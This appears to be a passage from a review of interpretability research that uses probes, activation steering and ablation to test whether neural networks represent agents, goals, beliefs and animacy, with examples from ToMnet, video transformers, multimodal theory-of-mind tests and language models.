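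Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, then probed each agent's network for the landmark that another agent would end up covering. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the network's raw input did worse, although the hidden layer is computed only from that input. The network had therefore made the others' destinations easier to decode, without any labels for them. But the probes beat chance from the first step, so they may partly have been picking up which landmark was nearest to each agent.

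A network doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can accurately read from its activations. *ORDO* (2026) gives an example from multimodal models that answer questions about changes of speed in videos. Probes could read the relevant information from the models' activations, but removing up to 16 of the directions the probes relied on changed the models' accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, or two of 164 questions. The models either didn't rely on those directions or had the same information elsewhere.

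To test use, researchers change the activations, leave the input alone and watch the output. One simple change is

x′ = x − 2 g(x) w / ‖w‖²

which reverses the sign of the probe's value, so that "red" becomes "blue". If the network uses this information, it should now predict that the shape will go to the blue block. Without the factor of 2, the probe's value becomes zero, which removes the information along that direction instead of reversing it.

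*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the best-known example, a network that predicts legal moves in a board game from the list of earlier moves. Researchers found the state of the board in the network's activations and changed those activations to match a different board position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the new position, even though the list of earlier moves had not changed.

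*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that the change also has to be selective. If it damages everything the network does, worse predictions about agents are no evidence that the altered part had anything to do with agents. Random changes of the same size are a useful comparison.

### What ToMnet's summary of an agent separates

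ToMnet compresses an agent's past episodes into a character embedding, so Rabinowitz and colleagues knew to look there for what the network represents about the agent. For the goal-seeking agents, this embedding had two numbers. The researchers plotted the embeddings of 100 agents and coloured each point by the agent's preferred object, which was not part of ToMnet's input. The points for each of the four objects occupied a different region. Embeddings based on no past episodes lay in the centre.

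The agents with limited sight were harder to summarize. Two numbers were too few for good predictions, and with eight the researchers could see no clear structure. They then made each embedding a probability distribution, q, and added a penalty for storing information:

penalty = β × D_KL(q ‖ standard normal distribution)

The term D_KL measures how much q differs from a default that is the same for every agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 during training, which pushed ToMnet to drop information that did little to improve its predictions.

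Four of the eight dimensions then carried no information. Two separated the three kinds of agent (blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory). The other two separated agents by preferred object, except that blind agents stayed at the default. This makes sense because an agent that can't see the objects gives little sign of which one it prefers. ToMnet may also have represented preferences without the penalty, even though the earlier plots didn't show them, since information can be present without being visible in a plot.

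The embeddings also separated the sighted agents without memory into two clusters. When Rabinowitz and colleagues set the embedding to the centre of each cluster in turn, ToMnet predicted that one kind of agent would explore anticlockwise and the other clockwise. The agents had learned to follow walls by either the left-hand or the right-hand rule, which the researchers hadn't known.

Changing the embedding changed ToMnet's predictions, as did replacing it with another agent's. However, ToMnet's design almost guarantees this, because the prediction network has no other access to the agent's past. In a generic predictor, researchers would first have to find out whether the network contains a summary of the agent's past.

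### Inside the video transformer

Hein and Diepold probed each layer of their video transformer, which usually passes BIB's preference test, for the current positions of the agent, its goal, and the keys and locks. The network has three stages of attention, each a block of five layers.

The probes generally did better in the deeper layers of each block. In the deeper layers of the first block, which processes the familiarization trials, they located the goal less accurately than the agent, key or lock. They did best in the second block, especially at locating the agent. In the third block, they located keys and locks much more accurately than agents or goals.

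Hein and Diepold conclude that the network implicitly represents the agents, goals and sub-goals that a Bayesian program would represent explicitly. For goals, the evidence from probes is weak. Each patch of the input comes with its coordinates, so some information about position is available from the start. At least half of the training episodes contain only one object, and in those a probe can find the goal by finding the object. The results for keys and locks are also ambiguous, as Hein and Diepold acknowledge, because the agent waits at the lock until the barrier disappears, and during that time a representation of the agent's position also gives the position of the key and lock. A better probe would use only scenes with two objects and test whether the activations identify the one the agent prefers.

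The patch-removal experiment gives better evidence of what the network uses because it changed the input and measured the effect. When the network did not rely most on the frames in which the agent reaches its object, it tended to rely on the agent's first step. That step shows only a direction, so the network would have to take the layout into account to infer the object from it.

Hein and Diepold also compared the network's activations after familiarization with an efficient agent and with an inefficient one. The activations differed in the lowest layers, but the difference almost disappeared in the higher ones. This helps explain why the network's average surprise at a needless detour was nearly the same for both agents. Some of the difference probably remained, though, because the network's accuracy on this test was well below the 50% expected if the agent's past had made no difference.

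### Altering beliefs in multimodal models

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered the parts of two multimodal models that seemed to matter for beliefs. Their test, GridToM, uses videos and written descriptions of two agents moving between three rooms. Each story has one version in which an open door lets the main character see what the other agent does, and another in which a closed door blocks the view and leaves the character with a false belief.

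Li and colleagues paired the stories with correct and incorrect statements about beliefs. They then trained a probe on every attention head, a component that draws information from other parts of the input, to distinguish the correct combinations from the incorrect ones. Many heads from the middle layers onwards allowed this. While the models answered new questions, the researchers altered the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes:

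new output = old output + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction given by the probe's weights, σ is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength of the change. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions about the character's belief. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
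| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, altered | 63.8 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, altered | 60.4 | 97.4 | 31.2 |
| People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

LLaVA-Next-Video originally got both versions right in only 0.8% of stories, so its answers hardly depended on what the character had seen. The change made its answers depend more on this and raised the score to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from independent guesses. With video alone, the same method raised the score from 0.4% to 16.4% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 5.2% to 18.6% for Qwen2-VL.

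The figures for the altered Qwen2-VL are inconsistent. If the model was right about 60.4% of true beliefs and 97.4% of false ones, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of stories, but the reported figure is 31.2%. The scores may come from different settings of the intervention. The size of this model's improvement is therefore uncertain.

The altered direction may also mark correct answers in general, which could raise the scores without representing anyone's beliefs. The probes learned to recognize correct statements, and Li and colleagues adapted their method from work on making language models answer truthfully. However, changing the heads towards what an all-seeing observer would believe helped less than changing them towards the character's own view, which counts against this explanation. A stronger control would apply the same change to questions about objects, such as which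 door is open. If those scores rose as much, the direction would not be specific to beliefs. Even a representation of beliefs would not be evidence about goals, because an observer can attribute goals without attributing beliefs.

### Video models trained on ordinary footage

The most recent layer-by-layer study of video predictors, *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, September 2026), does not cover agents. It trains linear probes on V-JEPA 2, which predicts learned representations, and VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels. Each probe's score is how often it gives a higher value to a random clip with the property it was trained to detect than to a random clip without it, so guessing scores 50%.

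Probes for camera movements, such as panning left or zooming in, averaged 90.2% to 93.8%, and the best layers were usually 60% to 70% of the way through the network. Probes for telling possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 stayed near chance at every layer. Probes for abnormal events reached 68.4% on V-JEPA 2 and 62.1% on VideoMAE-v2, with the best results in later layers.

Of these properties, abnormal events are the most closely related to agents, because they can include people acting unusually. But they can also include unusual interactions between objects or changes in the scene. A probe could detect many of them without information about what someone is trying to do.

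In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found much clearer information about physical events using the simpler IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, their probes' accuracy rose from near chance to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, the direction of a moving ball also became readable, and some attention heads began to concentrate on nearby patches.

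Joseph and colleagues tested whether this local processing mattered by suppressing it at that depth and training probes on what remained. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in direction that a probe accounted for. The last column is a control in which the probe classifies still images.

| Local attention suppressed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Still images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
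| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In both, over a smaller range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The damaged network lost information about motion and physical events but little about still images. Researchers could run the same experiment with agents and objects in place of moving and still scenes. They should also measure the network's prediction error, because the probe scores only measure what a probe can still read from the network.

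The study also suggests that a concept of agents might be hard to find. The ball's direction of motion was spread over about 40 to 50 separate directions in the activations. Changing one of these had almost no effect on the motion direction that the probes read out, while changing all of them together brought the readout to within half a degree of the target. If something as simple as a ball's motion is spread over this many activation directions, there may be no single "agent direction" to remove, even in a network that represents agents well.

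### What a convincing finding would look like

Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish people from rolling and falling objects. If the probe detects a concept of agents, it should also pick out dogs and plain shapes that start moving by themselves, without further training. It should not pick out a ball that follows the same path as one of those shapes after being pushed. If the probe works only for people, it is probably detecting what people look like.

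The researchers would then remove the direction, group of directions or component that the probe identified. Removing it should worsen the network's predictions of where people, dogs and self-moving shapes will go, but hardly affect its predictions about balls. The local attention that Joseph and colleagues suppressed would probably fail this test because the network seems to depend on it to predict every kind of motion.

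The researchers need a further test to tell whether the network represents goals. They could copy activations from a scene in which a shape pursued the red block into one in which it pursued the blue block. The predicted destination should then switch to the red block, wherever it is. Copying the same component between scenes of rolling balls should have no such effect.

The closest existing study for animacy is in text. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compares sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", where a person is the likely next word, with "The victim was blinded by the", where a thing is more likely. The researchers ran four language models on the second kind of sentence while copying in activations from the first kind along selected connections. They measured how much of the preference for an animate noun this restored:

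share restored = (preference after copying − preference in second sentence) / (preference in first sentence − preference in second sentence)

Restoring 85% of the preference took 1.74% of the connections in one model and 7% to 13% in the other three. Disabling the 20 most important connections reduced that share to less than 10% in every model, while disabling 20 random ones had no comparable effect.

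But these connections did not represent a fully general concept. When both the sentences and the possible next words changed, they produced the right preference only 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the complete models. The animate nouns in the original test were all words for people, so the study doesn't show whether the same connections handle dogs or moving shapes. It also measures the preference for animate over inanimate nouns, which could shrink if predictions about either kind got worse.

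*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% of a model's visual units most selective for faces impaired its recognition of faces in particular. Activating such units biased the model towards perceiving faces whatever the picture showed. But a face is only one sign of an agent, and the shapes in the animations shown to infants have no faces.

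In work on goals, Doering and colleagues changed a network's estimate of a simulated pedestrian's preferences, which shifted the destination it predicted. The shift was smaller, about 0.15 in probability, when they used preferences typical of the network's own estimates instead of hand-written ones. They had trained that part of the network with labels for preferences, so the result shows that a network can use a representation of preferences, but not that prediction alone would produce one.

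The transformer that Li, Yasuda and colleagues trained in 2024 would be a practical place to start. Its training included both self-moving shapes and objects that moved only when a spinner hit them, so researchers could look for a component that affects predictions about one but not the other. They are unlikely to find one, because the transformer scored poorly on the spinner tests, but probes could at least show whether it doesn't represent the difference or represents it without using it to make predictions.
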